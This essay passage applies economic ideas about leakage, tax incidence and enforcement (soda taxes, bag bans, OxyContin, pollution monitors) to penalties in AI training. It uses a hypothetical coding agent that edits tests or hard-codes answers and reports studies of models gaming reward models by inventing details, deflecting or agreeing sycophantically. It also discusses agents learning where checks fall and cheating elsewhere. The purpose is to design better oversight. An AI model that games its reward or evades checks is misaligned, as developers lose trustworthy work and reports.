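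Lipsey replies that damage does not always increase in this way. In the tariff example, Ng's argument holds when the fixed tariff is small but can fail when it is large. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), Lipsey again stresses that the effect of any one change depends on its context.

The coding agent's developer also knows whether to raise or lower the penalty, which Ng's argument assumes is unknown. If each run contains only one of the four acts and the KL formula holds, a penalty on test editing can only increase hard-coding, so the ideal penalty of 10 is too high, even if the developer doesn't know by how much. If the diversion share could be anywhere between 10% and 50%, with 30% as the best guess, a penalty near 4 is a more sensible starting point than 10.

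Arnold Harberger argued in 1971 that side effects matter only where the new policy affects a market that is already significantly distorted. He expected such markets to be few enough to study. Lipsey thinks that nearly every real market is distorted, and rejects general rules for partial reform. One such rule is that a small correction is always worthwhile because its benefits start immediately while its costs start near zero. Lipsey points out that this is true only if the correction does not push people into another market that is already distorted.

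Hard-coding is such a problem for the coding agent, and the developer can include it in the calculation. The first small penalty on test editing prevents 10 units of harm per deterred edit, causes 6 through hard-coding, and has almost no other drawbacks, so it is worth having. It would not be worth having if the diversion share were above 50%.

Lipsey argues that a government's partial reforms can still work when the goal is narrow, such as cutting a pollutant by a set amount at the lowest cost, and when someone can measure the main side effects. Lipsey says this applies to many problems between an employer and an employee, because the employer wants good work and can compare different ways of getting it. A developer is in a similar position but can also train the same model twice, with and without the penalty, and count how many of the edits deterred by the penalty were replaced by hard-coding.

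## Where behavior went when governments taxed or restricted it

Economists cannot rerun a year without a tax or ban, the way a developer can repeat a training run without a penalty, so they compare a place that adopted one with similar places that did not. If sales of a product fall by 30% in a taxed city and by 5% elsewhere over the same months, they attribute the 25-percentage-point difference to the tax. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that sales in both places would have followed the same trend without the tax, and that the tax had no effect in the comparison area. The second assumption is false if shoppers from the taxed city go there to buy.

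### Drink taxes and the city line

In January 2017, Philadelphia began charging distributors 1.5 cents per ounce of sweetened drink, including diet drinks. The tax came to about $1 on a two-liter bottle of soda that had sold for $1.56. In *The Impact of Soda Taxes*, Seiler, Tuchman and Yao (2020) studied weekly sales at 357 stores in the city and 870 in the surrounding area, using the stores more than six miles outside the city as the comparison group. Sales of taxed drinks fell by 46% in Philadelphia but rose in stores just beyond the city line.

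| Area | Stores | Change per store (ounces a week) | Total change (million ounces a week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 357 | −56,193 | −20.1 |
| 0–2 miles outside | 106 | +63,650 | +6.7 |
| 2–4 miles outside | 140 | +18,364 | +2.6 |
| 4–6 miles outside | 149 | +8,640 | +1.3 |

Stores outside the city gained 10.6 million ounces a week while those inside lost 20.1 million, which gives a diversion share of 0.53. Total sales therefore fell by only 22%. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 41%. If the 46% fall in the city is right, the diversion share could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.95.

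The average also combines drinks with very different results. For soda, the increase in sales outside the city fully offset the loss inside it, while for tea and coffee it offset about a third. Sales of containers of 20 ounces or less fell by 10% in the city and did not rise outside it, presumably because few people will drive to another town for one cold drink. Commuters probably did some of the cross-border shopping. About 64,500 people commute from Philadelphia to jobs within six miles of the city, and sales fell more at stores in neighborhoods with many commuters.

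Few shoppers switched to untaxed drinks. Sales of bottled water did not change significantly. Sales of natural juice, which has more sugar than most of the taxed drinks, rose by 9%, but the increase replaced only about 2.5% of the ounces that city stores lost.

Later work on several cities found less leakage. *Evaluation of Changes in Prices and Purchases* (Kaplan, White and colleagues, 2024) examined taxes in Philadelphia, Boulder, Oakland, Seattle and San Francisco, comparing each city with a weighted mix of untaxed places that matched its earlier sales and population. Purchases fell by 33% on average in the taxed cities. In bordering areas they changed by −2.4% (confidence interval −12.8% to 8.1%), so there was no sign of cross-border shopping.

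That result is weak evidence against the Philadelphia finding. Kaplan and colleagues defined the bordering areas by the first three digits of the ZIP code, and their list includes southern New Jersey but none of Philadelphia's Pennsylvania suburbs. These ZIP areas are also large, whereas almost two-thirds of the extra sales in Seiler and colleagues' data were within two miles of the city. The choice of border also affected an earlier estimate. In 2019, Roberto and colleagues looked only at Pennsylvania stores within three miles of Philadelphia and found about half as much cross-border shopping as Seiler and colleagues did.

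Evidence from other cities is mixed. *Evaluation of the sugar-sweetened beverage tax in Oakland, United States, 2015–2019* found that purchases fell by 26.8% compared with nearby Richmond, with no significant rise across the border. *Investigation of spillover effects of a sugar-sweetened beverage tax on beverage purchasing* (2026) cites other research that found some cross-border shopping near Oakland, but not in the areas bordering Seattle. In its own data, sales of taxed soda were 7% higher in parts of King County farther from Seattle, but over two years the difference could have been due to chance. The review *Outcomes Following Taxation of Sugar-Sweetened Beverages* (2022) found that most studies of local US taxes reported some increase across the border.

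Distance may explain part of the variation. No Philadelphia store in Seiler and colleagues' data was more than 3.7 miles from an untaxed one. A national tax leaves most people too far from an untaxed store to shop there, and it also gives manufacturers a reason to change the product. According to *Effectiveness and Policy Determinants of Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Taxes*, one year after a national levy began in the United Kingdom in 2018, people there were buying as much soft drink as before, but the drinks were less harmful because they contained 10% less sugar.

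### Who bears the cost of a tax

Philadelphia charges its tax to distributors, but Seiler and colleagues found that shelf prices rose by 97% of the tax. The economist Cawley notes that the division of a tax between buyers and sellers, called its incidence, doesn't depend on which side the law charges. Most of the burden falls on the side that can adjust less easily.

Suppose buyers give up 1 bottle a day for each cent that their price rises, and sellers supply 2 fewer for each cent that they lose on a bottle. A tax of 30 cents opens a 30-cent gap between what buyers pay and what sellers keep. The market settles when both sides have cut back by the same number of bottles:

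1 × rise in buyers' price = 2 × fall in what sellers keep

The two changes must add up to 30 cents, so buyers pay 20 cents more, sellers keep 10 cents less, and sales fall by 20 bottles. The split is the same whether the law charges sellers or buyers. If it charges sellers, they raise the price by 20 cents and absorb the other 10. If it charges buyers, sellers have to cut the price by 10 cents, and buyers then add the 30-cent tax.

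Now suppose an untaxed shop opens nearby, and buyers give up 4 bottles for each cent instead of 1. The price to buyers then rises by only 10 cents, sellers lose 20, and sales fall by 40 bottles. The buyers' share of the tax has dropped from two-thirds to one-third because they have somewhere else to go. In general,

buyers' share = sellers' responsiveness / (sellers' responsiveness + buyers' responsiveness)

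During the First World War, Coca-Cola absorbed all of a soda tax instead of raising its price. In Philadelphia, sellers passed nearly all of a soda tax on to buyers, even though many buyers could shop outside the city. If a tax falls mainly on whichever side responds less to price, sellers there must have been even more responsive than buyers, which is plausible if distributors can easily sell elsewhere.

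The burden also differed among buyers. Sales fell by about 10% more in the richest neighborhoods than in the poorest, although prices rose slightly less in the richest. Seiler and colleagues suspect that richer households could more easily drive to an untaxed store, which would leave poorer households paying the tax more often. Cawley, Frisvold and colleagues, in *The Impact of the Philadelphia Beverage Tax on Prices and Product Availability*, collected prices by hand and also found that stores in poorer neighborhoods passed on more of the tax. They found that stores farther from untaxed competitors did too, but Seiler and colleagues found no effect of distance on prices.

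### From carryout bags to trash bags

Shoppers can also avoid a rule without going anywhere, by buying a similar product that the rule doesn't cover. Many California cities and counties banned thin plastic carryout bags at food stores and required a fee for paper ones. They left other disposable bags unregulated, as *Bag "Leakage"* (Taylor, 2017) explains. The final version of the paper, *Bag leakage* (Taylor, 2019), used differences in where and when these rules took effect to measure changes in trash bag sales. The sales records covered 546 retailers, according to Chicago Booth, the business school that supplied them.

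The rules eliminated 40 million pounds of carryout bags, but people bought 12 million pounds more trash bags, for a diversion share of 0.30. Sales of small trash bags rose by 120%, medium ones by 64% and tall kitchen bags by only 6%. This suggests that people had lined small bins with free carryout bags and now had to buy bags of a similar size. A later California study, which the University of Georgia describes in *Plastic bag bans may drive other bag sales*, found the same pattern. Sales of 4-gallon bags rose by 55–75% and of 8-gallon bags by 87–110%, while sales of 13-gallon bags hardly changed.

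The diversion share depends on whether bags are counted or weighed. Taylor estimates that people had reused 12–22% of carryout bags as trash bags. If they replaced each of those with one bought bag, the diversion share was 0.12–0.22 by number, but 0.30 by weight because trash bags are heavier. Neither figure measures harm directly. A thin bag that blows into a river may do more damage than a heavier one in a landfill, in which case the rules did more good than the weights imply.

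In another study by Taylor, which the agricultural economists' association AAEA summarizes in *It's in the bag?*, only about 1.8% of grocery sales moved to unregulated stores or restaurants. A free bag is worth little compared with the effort of the trip, whereas a Philadelphia family could save several dollars by buying several large bottles outside the city.

### From air to water, and from plant to plant

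Firms may respond to a rule with substitutes that an outsider would not think of. Under the US Clean Air Act, a county breaks the standard for an air pollutant if even one monitor reads too high, and the state must then reduce the pollution. In *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, Gibson (2019) studied the emissions that large industrial plants report to the federal government. In practice, states appeared to regulate only plants within about a kilometer of a monitor that had exceeded the limit. Compared with other plants, the regulated plants cut their particulate emissions into the air by 38% and increased their emissions into water by 105%.

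Some equipment that cleans exhaust makes this shift almost automatic. A wet scrubber sprays liquid into a smokestack to catch particles, and the plant then has to dispose of the dirty liquid. The working paper *Regulation-induced pollution substitution* (Gibson, 2016) mentions a power plant that installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality and emptied the waste into the Allegheny River.

By weight, the plants' average emissions into air were about six times their emissions into water. If a plant emitted 600 pounds into the air and 100 into water before the rule, the rule would remove 228 pounds from the air and add 105 to the water, a diversion share of about 0.46. But the confidence interval for the increase in water emissions runs from 6% to nearly 300%, so the true share could be close to zero or above one. A pound emitted into water may also do more or less harm than a pound emitted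 into air.

Firms also moved pollution between their plants. For each plant that came under regulation, air emissions rose by 13% at the same firm's plants in counties that met the standard. The average affected firm had 1.4 regulated plants and 21 others to which it could shift emissions, and Gibson calculated that these shifts offset 57% of the reduction. The published article reports 11% instead of 13%, which would make the offset about 49%. The counties that received the extra pollution had cleaner air and about a third as many people, so the harm may have fallen by more than the emissions did.

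Earlier studies had found no shift from air to water pollution. They treated every plant in an offending county as regulated, and when Gibson did the same, the shift no longer appeared. A developer could similarly miss a substitute behavior by averaging over many tasks to which the penalty never applies.

### From OxyContin to heroin

A moderate diversion share can still do great damage if the substitute is much more harmful. OxyContin, a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, is designed to release its dose over 12 hours, but people who misused it often crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010, its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped distributing the original pills and switched to a version that is hard to crush.

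*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compares states with high and low rates of OxyContin misuse, which ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. After a pill that was harder to abuse replaced the original in 2010, misuse fell by nearly half in the states where it had been highest. Heroin deaths had followed almost the same path in both groups of states before 2010, but from 2011 they rose faster where OxyContin misuse had been common. Alpert and colleagues estimate that each percentage-point drop in misuse caused by the new pill led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Total overdose deaths did not change.

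*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019) used other methods and similarly concluded that one heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented. The diversion share, measured in deaths, was therefore about 1.

The share of users who switched is much less certain, because Alpert and colleagues had no state data on heroin use. They cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which 33% had replaced the drug with others, 70% of them with heroin. Only 3% had stopped using drugs. If the 3% refers to everyone in the survey, about 64% of those who gave up OxyContin switched to heroin. The respondents were in treatment for addiction, so they may have been more likely than other users to switch.

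Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, dispute the earlier finding that reformulated OxyContin drove people to heroin. They used sales records, released after a court case, that separate OxyContin from generic oxycodone, which users could still crush. Between 2006 and 2012, OxyContin made up 3% of oxycodone pills and about 20% of the total dose. In cities where misuse had been common, about 68% of the lost OxyContin sales moved to generic oxycodone. Heroin deaths later rose where people had used a lot of generic oxycodone, and Zhang and Guth found no effect of the reformulation on those deaths. When they left generic oxycodone out of their analysis, they reproduced the earlier finding.

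Zhang and Guth disagree with Alpert and colleagues about which substitute mattered more, but neither group found that total deaths fell. The policy may have achieved little because an almost identical drug remained available, as Zhang and Guth argue, or it may also have pushed some people to a deadlier drug, as Alpert and colleagues argue.

The effects may also have changed over time. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that the reformulation stimulated illegal drug markets to grow over a longer period. But Alpert told the American Economic Association that fewer people might start misusing opioids, a benefit that would take years to appear.

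### From e-cigarettes to cigarettes

Restrictions on e-cigarettes raise a similar concern, because smoking is much more dangerous than vaping. *E-cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales* (Friedman, Liber and colleagues, 2023) compared places that restricted flavored e-cigarettes with places that did not. Stores sold an extra 12 to 15 cigarettes for each e-cigarette pod they no longer sold, depending on the version of the paper. A pod contains roughly as much nicotine as a pack of 20 cigarettes, so the diversion share is 0.6 to 0.75.

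Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre reported a similar pattern in 2024 from a survey of young adults. Daily vaping fell by 3.6 percentage points in states with flavor restrictions, relative to other states, while daily smoking rose by 2.2 points. If the new smokers would otherwise have vaped, the diversion share was 0.61. Cotti, Courtemanche and colleagues found in 2022 that taxes on e-cigarettes also increased cigarette sales.

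Researchers disagree about how much of this the restrictions caused. Several took effect around 2020, when an outbreak of lung injuries among people who vaped and then the pandemic could also have changed people's habits. Store records also miss most sales by vape shops and websites, so people may have cut back on vaping less than the records suggest.

A broader ban in Massachusetts had a different result. In June 2020, the state extended its ban on flavored e-cigarettes to menthol cigarettes. Asare and colleagues estimated in 2022 that, compared with other states, sales of menthol cigarettes fell by about 370 packs per 1,000 people every four weeks, while sales of other cigarettes rose by about 120. Total cigarette sales therefore fell, with a diversion share of roughly a third. The Tax Foundation, a research group that opposes such bans, replied that many of the missing sales had moved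 to neighboring states such as New Hampshire.

### New York's congestion charge

On January 5, 2025, New York City began charging most drivers $9 to enter Manhattan below 60th Street during the day. The charge targets congestion fairly directly, since each extra car in a crowded area slows everyone else down. It could still cause leakage if drivers went around the zone and crowded other roads. The official environmental review predicted that some trucks would avoid the zone by taking highways through the Bronx.

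Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), used Google Maps data to compare the city's traffic with traffic in other US cities. In the first months of the charge, average speeds inside the tolled zone rose by more than a tenth. Traffic also moved faster on roads outside the zone that drivers often use to get there. Driving into Manhattan and driving on the roads that lead there are complements, so charging for the first also reduced the second. A Cornell University study later in 2025 found that fine-particle pollution fell inside the zone and, by a smaller amount, in the rest of the city and its suburbs.

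These results suggest that a well-aimed charge need not push the problem elsewhere, but they do not give a diversion share because average speeds do not show how many vehicles took another route. The averages could also hide extra trucks on a few roads in the Bronx. Data from the first months provide little evidence about slower responses, such as businesses moving out of the zone.

### An analogy with the qualities of AI output

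The idea of tax incidence suggests asking which qualities of an AI's output suffer when a developer adds a penalty in training. The quality that suffers may not be the one the penalty targets. This is only an analogy, because a model's output has no buyers or sellers and no price that divides the loss between its qualities, so the formula for a tax burden does not apply.

Suppose the coding agent's developer deducts points for long answers. The agent could shorten its code, its explanation or its warnings about untested cases. If shorter code fails more tests, the agent loses reward, so training will tend to protect the code. The warnings are likely to be cut first because nothing in the reward protects them. The penalty therefore falls mainly on unrewarded qualities, much as a sales tax falls mainly on shoppers who can't drive to an untaxed store. Wang and Huang's model, described earlier,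 leads to a similar prediction, since an agent in that model puts too little effort into whatever its evaluation omits.

The analogy also suggests a test in which the developer trains the agent with the length penalty, then repeats the training with a small reward for accurate warnings. If the explanation becomes shorter instead, the reward has shifted the loss from the warnings to the explanation. If neither gets worse, the agent may have been repeating itself beforehand, and the penalty did little harm.

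### What makes leakage high or low

The next table applies some of these diversion shares to the invented coding agent, whose test editing does 10 units of harm and whose hard-coding does 20. It uses the earlier formula: the harm of the act minus the diversion share times the harm of the substitute.

| Real case | Diversion share | Best penalty on test editing if hard-coding had this share |
|---|---|---|
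| Small drinks in Philadelphia, to stores outside the city | about 0 | 10 |
| Carryout bags to trash bags, by weight | 0.30 | 4 |
| Air pollution to water pollution, by weight | about 0.46 | 0.8 |
| All taxed drinks in Philadelphia, to stores outside the city | 0.53 | none |
| OxyContin to generic oxycodone, where misuse was common | 0.68 | none |
| Soda in Philadelphia, to stores outside the city | about 1 | none |

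These shares may not be typical, because economists are more likely to study leakage where they already suspect it. Most of the estimates are also imprecise. A developer can learn more from the differences between the cases than from the average.

Leakage was highest where the substitute was almost the same as the original product. A bottle of soda from a New Jersey store is identical to one from Philadelphia, and generic oxycodone contains the same drug as OxyContin. Water is a much poorer substitute for soda, and its sales did not rise. Leakage also depends on how easy it is to switch. Small bottles of the same soda were available outside the city, but the saving on a single bottle did not justify the trip.

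Wider coverage reduces leakage by removing the nearest substitutes. Chicago first banned only thin plastic bags, and Homonoff, Kao and colleagues (2022) found that stores responded by giving away thicker ones. When the city replaced the ban with a small tax on all disposable bags, use fell sharply. Seiler and colleagues calculate that a drink tax over a larger area could cut sales further and raise more money. The developer of the coding agent would gain more from a detector that covers both kinds of cheating than from a larger penalty on one.

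The time behavior takes to settle after a tax or restriction varies. In Philadelphia, shoppers changed their habits within about four months and then kept to them until the data ended in September 2018. At the regulated plants in Gibson's study, most of the fall in air emissions came in the second year of regulation. Illegal drug markets kept changing for years. An early evaluation is therefore most reliable when substitutes already exist and people know about them, but it can miss leakage that requires new equipment or new suppliers.

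These three factors should also apply to trained models, but the numbers should not carry over. A shopper's trip takes time and fuel. For a model, the nearest equivalents are the KL penalty and how rarely the model already produces the substitute. Training can strengthen only behavior that appears in the model's own attempts, whereas a person can try an alternative after hearing about it from a friend. The model may therefore never learn some substitutes, but one that appears even occasionally can spread quickly, because a single training run may include thousands of attempts at a task. A model's time to adjust is the number of training steps, which is another reason to recalculate the penalty as training proceeds.

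## Deciding how often to check and how much to penalize

A penalty deters an act only to the extent that somebody notices it. If the detector misses some of the coding agent's test edits, the developer can compensate by checking more thoroughly or by deducting more points for each edit the detector finds. Evidence from companies and from language models favors more frequent checks. The economics of crime gives some support to checking rarely and penalizing heavily, which seems to be the cheapest policy because checks cost money and larger deductions don't.

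### Dividing the harm by the chance of being caught

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, asked how many offenses a government should prevent, given that police and courts cost money. If catching offenders cost nothing, the government would catch all of them, and the best fine would equal the harm from one more offense, as in Pigou's rule. If some offenders escape, the expected penalty has to equal the harm. For people who care only about their average gain or loss, FindLaw's legal encyclopedia gives the rule as

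best penalty = harm / probability of being caught

The probability of being caught is how often somebody checks multiplied by how often a check succeeds. Suppose the coding agent's developer checks half of all runs, and a check finds 80% of test edits but only 40% of hard-coding. The chance of being caught is then 40% for test editing and 20% for hard-coding. The penalty should be the harm divided by this chance, which is 10 / 0.4 = 25 for a test edit and 20 / 0.2 = 100 for hard-coding. Hard-coding does twice the harm but needs four times the penalty, because a check is half as likely to find it.

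Catching offenders also costs money. Becker shows that if the government catches everyone and can only change the fine, the fine should cover the harm plus the cost of catching one more offender. By this rule, a test edit that does 10 units of harm and takes reviewer time worth 2 units to catch would carry a penalty of 12. Becker also shows that if the fine is fixed and the government can deter more people only by catching more offenders, it should usually tolerate more offenses than it would if enforcement were free.

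In Becker's model, if a government can adjust both the chance of catching offenders and the size of the fine, and only the expected penalty matters, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and impose enormous fines. Becker suggests that saving money on police helps explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals severely but caught relatively few.

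The policy has practical limits. Offenders cannot pay more than they own, and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. If every offense carries the maximum penalty, the penalties also stop deterring offenders from choosing a worse offense over a lesser one. A training penalty isn't limited by what the offender owns, but a developer may want to cap deductions to keep training stable. By the formula, the lowest acceptable chance of detection is then the harm divided by the largest usable penalty. With a cap of 50, the detector has to catch at least 20% of test edits and 40% of hard-coding.

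### Why equal expected penalties can deter differently

People often care about the risk of a loss as well as its average size. Suppose someone with $100 faces either a certain fine of $20 or a 20% chance of losing the whole $100. Both cost $20 on average, but a person who dislikes risk will fear the second more, and a person who likes risk will prefer it. In Becker's model, raising the chance of conviction therefore deters people who like risk more than raising the fine by the same percentage does, while the reverse is true of people who dislike risk.

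Judges and others with court experience often say that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. Becker also cites two studies of seven serious crimes in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. He concludes that offenders tend to like risk, at least at the levels of punishment they face. This conclusion depends on the model, and offenders could instead find a small chance of punishment easy to ignore.

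A model in training has no comparable attitude to risk. KL-regularized training aims to maximize average reward minus the KL penalty, so in theory a guaranteed loss of 10 has the same effect as a one-in-five chance of losing 50. But the algorithm has to estimate that average from a limited number of attempts, and rare large penalties make the estimate less reliable. If a test edit has a probability p of being caught and an expected penalty of 10, the standard deviation of the penalty is 10 × √((1 − p) / p).

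| Chance of being caught | Penalty for a test edit | Expected penalty | Typical deviation from it (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 44 |
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 70 |

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at a task, four honest and four with edited tests, and every attempt earns one point before penalties. If each edit has a 5% chance of being detected, all four go undetected in 81% of such groups, and training treats them like honest work. If the detector catches one edit and deducts 200 points, that edit has an advantage of −175, but the three it missed have an advantage of +25, the same as the honest attempts. The errors cancel out over a very large number of groups, but training may end before then.

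Becker's rule does not hold at all in this example under the original version of GRPO, which divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. The edit that the detector caught has an advantage of about −2.6, and each other attempt has an advantage of about +0.4, whether the penalty is 20 or 200. A larger penalty therefore cannot make up for rare checks, so the developer has to check more often.

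### Ecuador's tax notices

The calculations so far treat the chance of being caught as a single number. But a tax authority may check one line of a tax return much more closely than another, and a firm can respond by changing the line the authority doesn't check.

Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal studied an example of this in Ecuador in *Dodging the Taxman* (2017). In 2011 and 2012, the country's tax authority e-mailed almost 8,000 notices to firms whose tax returns showed less revenue than it had calculated from the records of their customers, credit card companies, customs and banks. It asked each firm to correct a return from an earlier year, so the firms could change what they had reported but not the business they had done.

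Between 11% and 19% of firms filed a correction after the notice, depending on the year of the return, and firms with large discrepancies were about as likely to respond as firms with small ones. Some e-mails never arrived. The authority also could not prosecute a firm for failing to respond unless it had delivered the notice by hand, which was too expensive. The probability in Becker's formula has to include the chance that a penalty follows detection, and that chance was low for these firms.

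Firms that increased their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy when the notice stated the authority's figure, but only 36 cents when it mentioned a discrepancy without giving a figure. In both cases, they also raised their reported costs by an average of 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. With a discrepancy of $100,000, a typical firm that was told the figure reported about $93,000 more revenue but only about $3,700 more taxable profit. At Ecuador's 25% tax rate, the correction brought in less than $1,000 in extra tax.

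Some of the added costs may have been genuine. Tax officials looked for low profits relative to revenue when deciding which firms to audit, so a firm could avoid attention by leaving out both sales and expenses. In 26% of all returns, including those of firms that received no notice, reported costs were lower than other records showed. But honest mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the pattern. More than a quarter of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue, and firms often put the new expenses under headings that are hard to verify, most commonly "Other Administrative Costs".

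A larger fine for hidden revenue would have done little to change the behavior of firms that had already corrected their revenue. In a research brief on the study, Carrillo and colleagues say that such cross-checks could become more useful as records cover more transactions and governments get better at checking the rest of the return. Similarly, checking the coding agent's test file in every run instead of every other run would do nothing about hard-coding.

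### Cleaner air on monitored days

Polluters can also respond to the timing of checks. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a fixed schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to estimate pollution near these monitors and found significantly worse air on the days they were off.

The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which Zou takes as a sign that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood product manufacturing and mining.

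The average gap was small, at 1.6% according to a press report reposted on Slashdot as *Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon* (2021). If the air was 1.6% dirtier on five days out of six, the monitors understated average pollution by about 1.3%. The same report gives a reason to think the schedule caused the gap. When a monitor shut down for good, pollution on the days it would have run rose to the level of the other days.

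Some local governments may have gone further by turning monitors off when they expected bad air. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 US monitors for signs of such shutdowns and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of suspicious monitors.

A regulator could take the same number of readings on randomly chosen days, so nobody could plan around them. The coding agent can't look up a schedule, but it could learn the pattern of checks through training. If the developer checks only Python tasks, for example, the agent may learn to cheat only in other languages.

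### Reward without matching quality

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested several of these ideas by training small language models. In economics, rent-seeking means trying to gain income without creating matching value, for example by lobbying for a monopoly. Wang and colleagues compare a model in training to a firm and its reward model to a regulator. They define rent as reward that the quality of a response does not justify.

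They trained one model from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, and built a reward model from each. Both reward models picked the better of two responses about 80% of the time, so neither had an advantage in accuracy. To measure quality, Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of two larger reward models. They put the quality score and the training reward on the same scale and calculated

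share of the gain without matching quality = 1 − (rise in quality score / rise in training reward)

If the training reward rises by 2 and quality by 1.2, the share of the reward gain not matched by quality is 40%. Wang and colleagues trained each model against each reward model for 600 steps and repeated every combination three times. The average share ranged from 41% to 66%. It was higher for the Llama model, which they attribute to its weaker starting point leaving it less real quality to gain.

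Most of the unjustified reward came late in training. In one run with the Qwen model and the Qwen reward model, the unjustified share was 7% after 50 steps and 39% after 600. Quality leveled off at about step 370 while the reward continued to rise. A KL penalty probably prevented quality from collapsing by keeping the model fairly close to its original behavior.

The two reward models were equally accurate but had different weaknesses. To see how these weaknesses affected the trained models, Wang and colleagues asked those models 300 factual questions and about 300 questions on things that don't exist, such as the main provisions of an invented law. An honest answer to the second kind would say that the model could not verify that the thing existed.

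| Model and reward model | Share of the gain without matching quality | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before this training | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen reward model | 41% | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama reward model | 43% | 21% | 67% | 17% |
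| Llama, before this training | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen reward model | 61% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, trained on the Llama reward model | 66% | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, even when the details were false, and models trained on it invented details almost every time. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to responses that looked diligent, and models trained on it usually explained how to look up the answer instead of giving one. Both models trained on the Llama reward model also answered far fewer ordinary questions correctly. A developer who tracked only invented details would miss this and conclude that the training had made both models more honest.

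The scores at the start of training did not fully predict this result. The Llama reward model initially scored the Llama model's invented answers higher than its honest admissions of uncertainty, yet the Llama model learned to invent less. Deflecting may have scored higher than either, or the reward model may have had different preferences among the new kinds of responses that appeared during training.

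Both reward models also failed to penalize sycophancy, in this case agreeing with a wrong answer the user suggested. Agreeing scored about the same as not agreeing, and training left the rate of sycophancy roughly unchanged. Without a penalty, a behavior may therefore just persist, but it tends to become more common when it earns extra reward.

Training the reward model on more comparisons reduced the problem. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues took 64 responses to each prompt and picked the one with the highest reward. The share of the reward gain not matched by better quality averaged 0.42 when the reward models had learned from 5,000 comparisons and 0.17 when they had learned from 80,000. Using a reward model from the same family as the model it scored made little difference. Reward models gave their own family's responses a bonus of about 0.1 standard deviations, but this did not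 increase the unjustified reward a model gained.

### Rare severe checks and frequent mild ones

Wang and colleagues then added random checks to training with the Qwen model and the Qwen reward model. Unchecked responses received their usual reward, while checked responses received their quality score minus a fine for unjustified reward above a set allowance. About 90% of the original model's responses would have fallen within this allowance.

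They varied the chance of a check and the fine rate but kept their product at 1. Suppose a response exceeded the allowance by 0.5. With checks on 2% of responses and a fine rate of 50, it had a 2% chance of losing 25 points. With checks on 20% and a rate of 5, it had a 20% chance of losing 2.5 points. The average loss is 0.5 points in both cases, so Becker's model predicts the same deterrence.

Because the checks fed the quality score into training, that score was no longer an independent measure of the result. Wang and colleagues therefore used two judge models from another family to compare each trained model's responses with the original model's on 300 prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judges preferred the trained model's response.

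| Training condition | Responses checked | Fine rate | Win rate | Share of the gain without matching quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | – | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| Random checks | 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| Random checks | 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| Random checks | 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| Random checks without a fine | 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| Checks on suspicious responses | 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 | 0.05 |
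| Quality score for every response | 100% | – | 0.757 | −0.26 |
| Length penalty | 0% | – | 0.604 | 0.60 |
| Lower score of two reward models | 0% | – | 0.614 | 0.22 |

Frequent mild checks worked better than rare severe ones, which halved the share of unjustified reward but barely changed the win rate. The win rate rose by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the chance of a check (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5 points). Most of the improvement came between a 2% and a 5% chance of a check. Going from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of checks but added only another half point.

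Part of the reason is probably that rare penalties add noise to training. The most negative advantage in any update was −28.7 when 2% of responses were checked, −7.5 when 20% were, and −1.3 when none were, so a few fined responses could dominate an update. Frequent checks also help because every checked response receives a more accurate score. To separate this from the effect of the fine, Wang and colleagues ran a version that checked 5% of responses without fining any. Its win rate was 0.680, against 0.709 with the fine, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the fine. They ran this comparison only at 5%, so better scores may explain more of the improvement at 20%.

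Two common remedies for reward hacking produced lower win rates than training with no checks at all. The first, a length penalty, kept responses close to their original length in short test runs, but over the full 600 steps responses shrank to an average of 152 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), compared with 424 without the penalty. With the penalty, the win rate was 0.604 and the share of unjustified reward rose to 0.60.

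The second remedy was an ensemble, which scored each response with both reward models and used the lower score. Responses grew to 728 tokens, and the win rate was 0.614. The evidence against the ensemble is weaker than the evidence against the length penalty. The ensemble's two runs differed more than most, and although the judges preferred the responses from training without checks, the ensemble's responses had a slightly higher quality score.

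### Bunching below the threshold for a check

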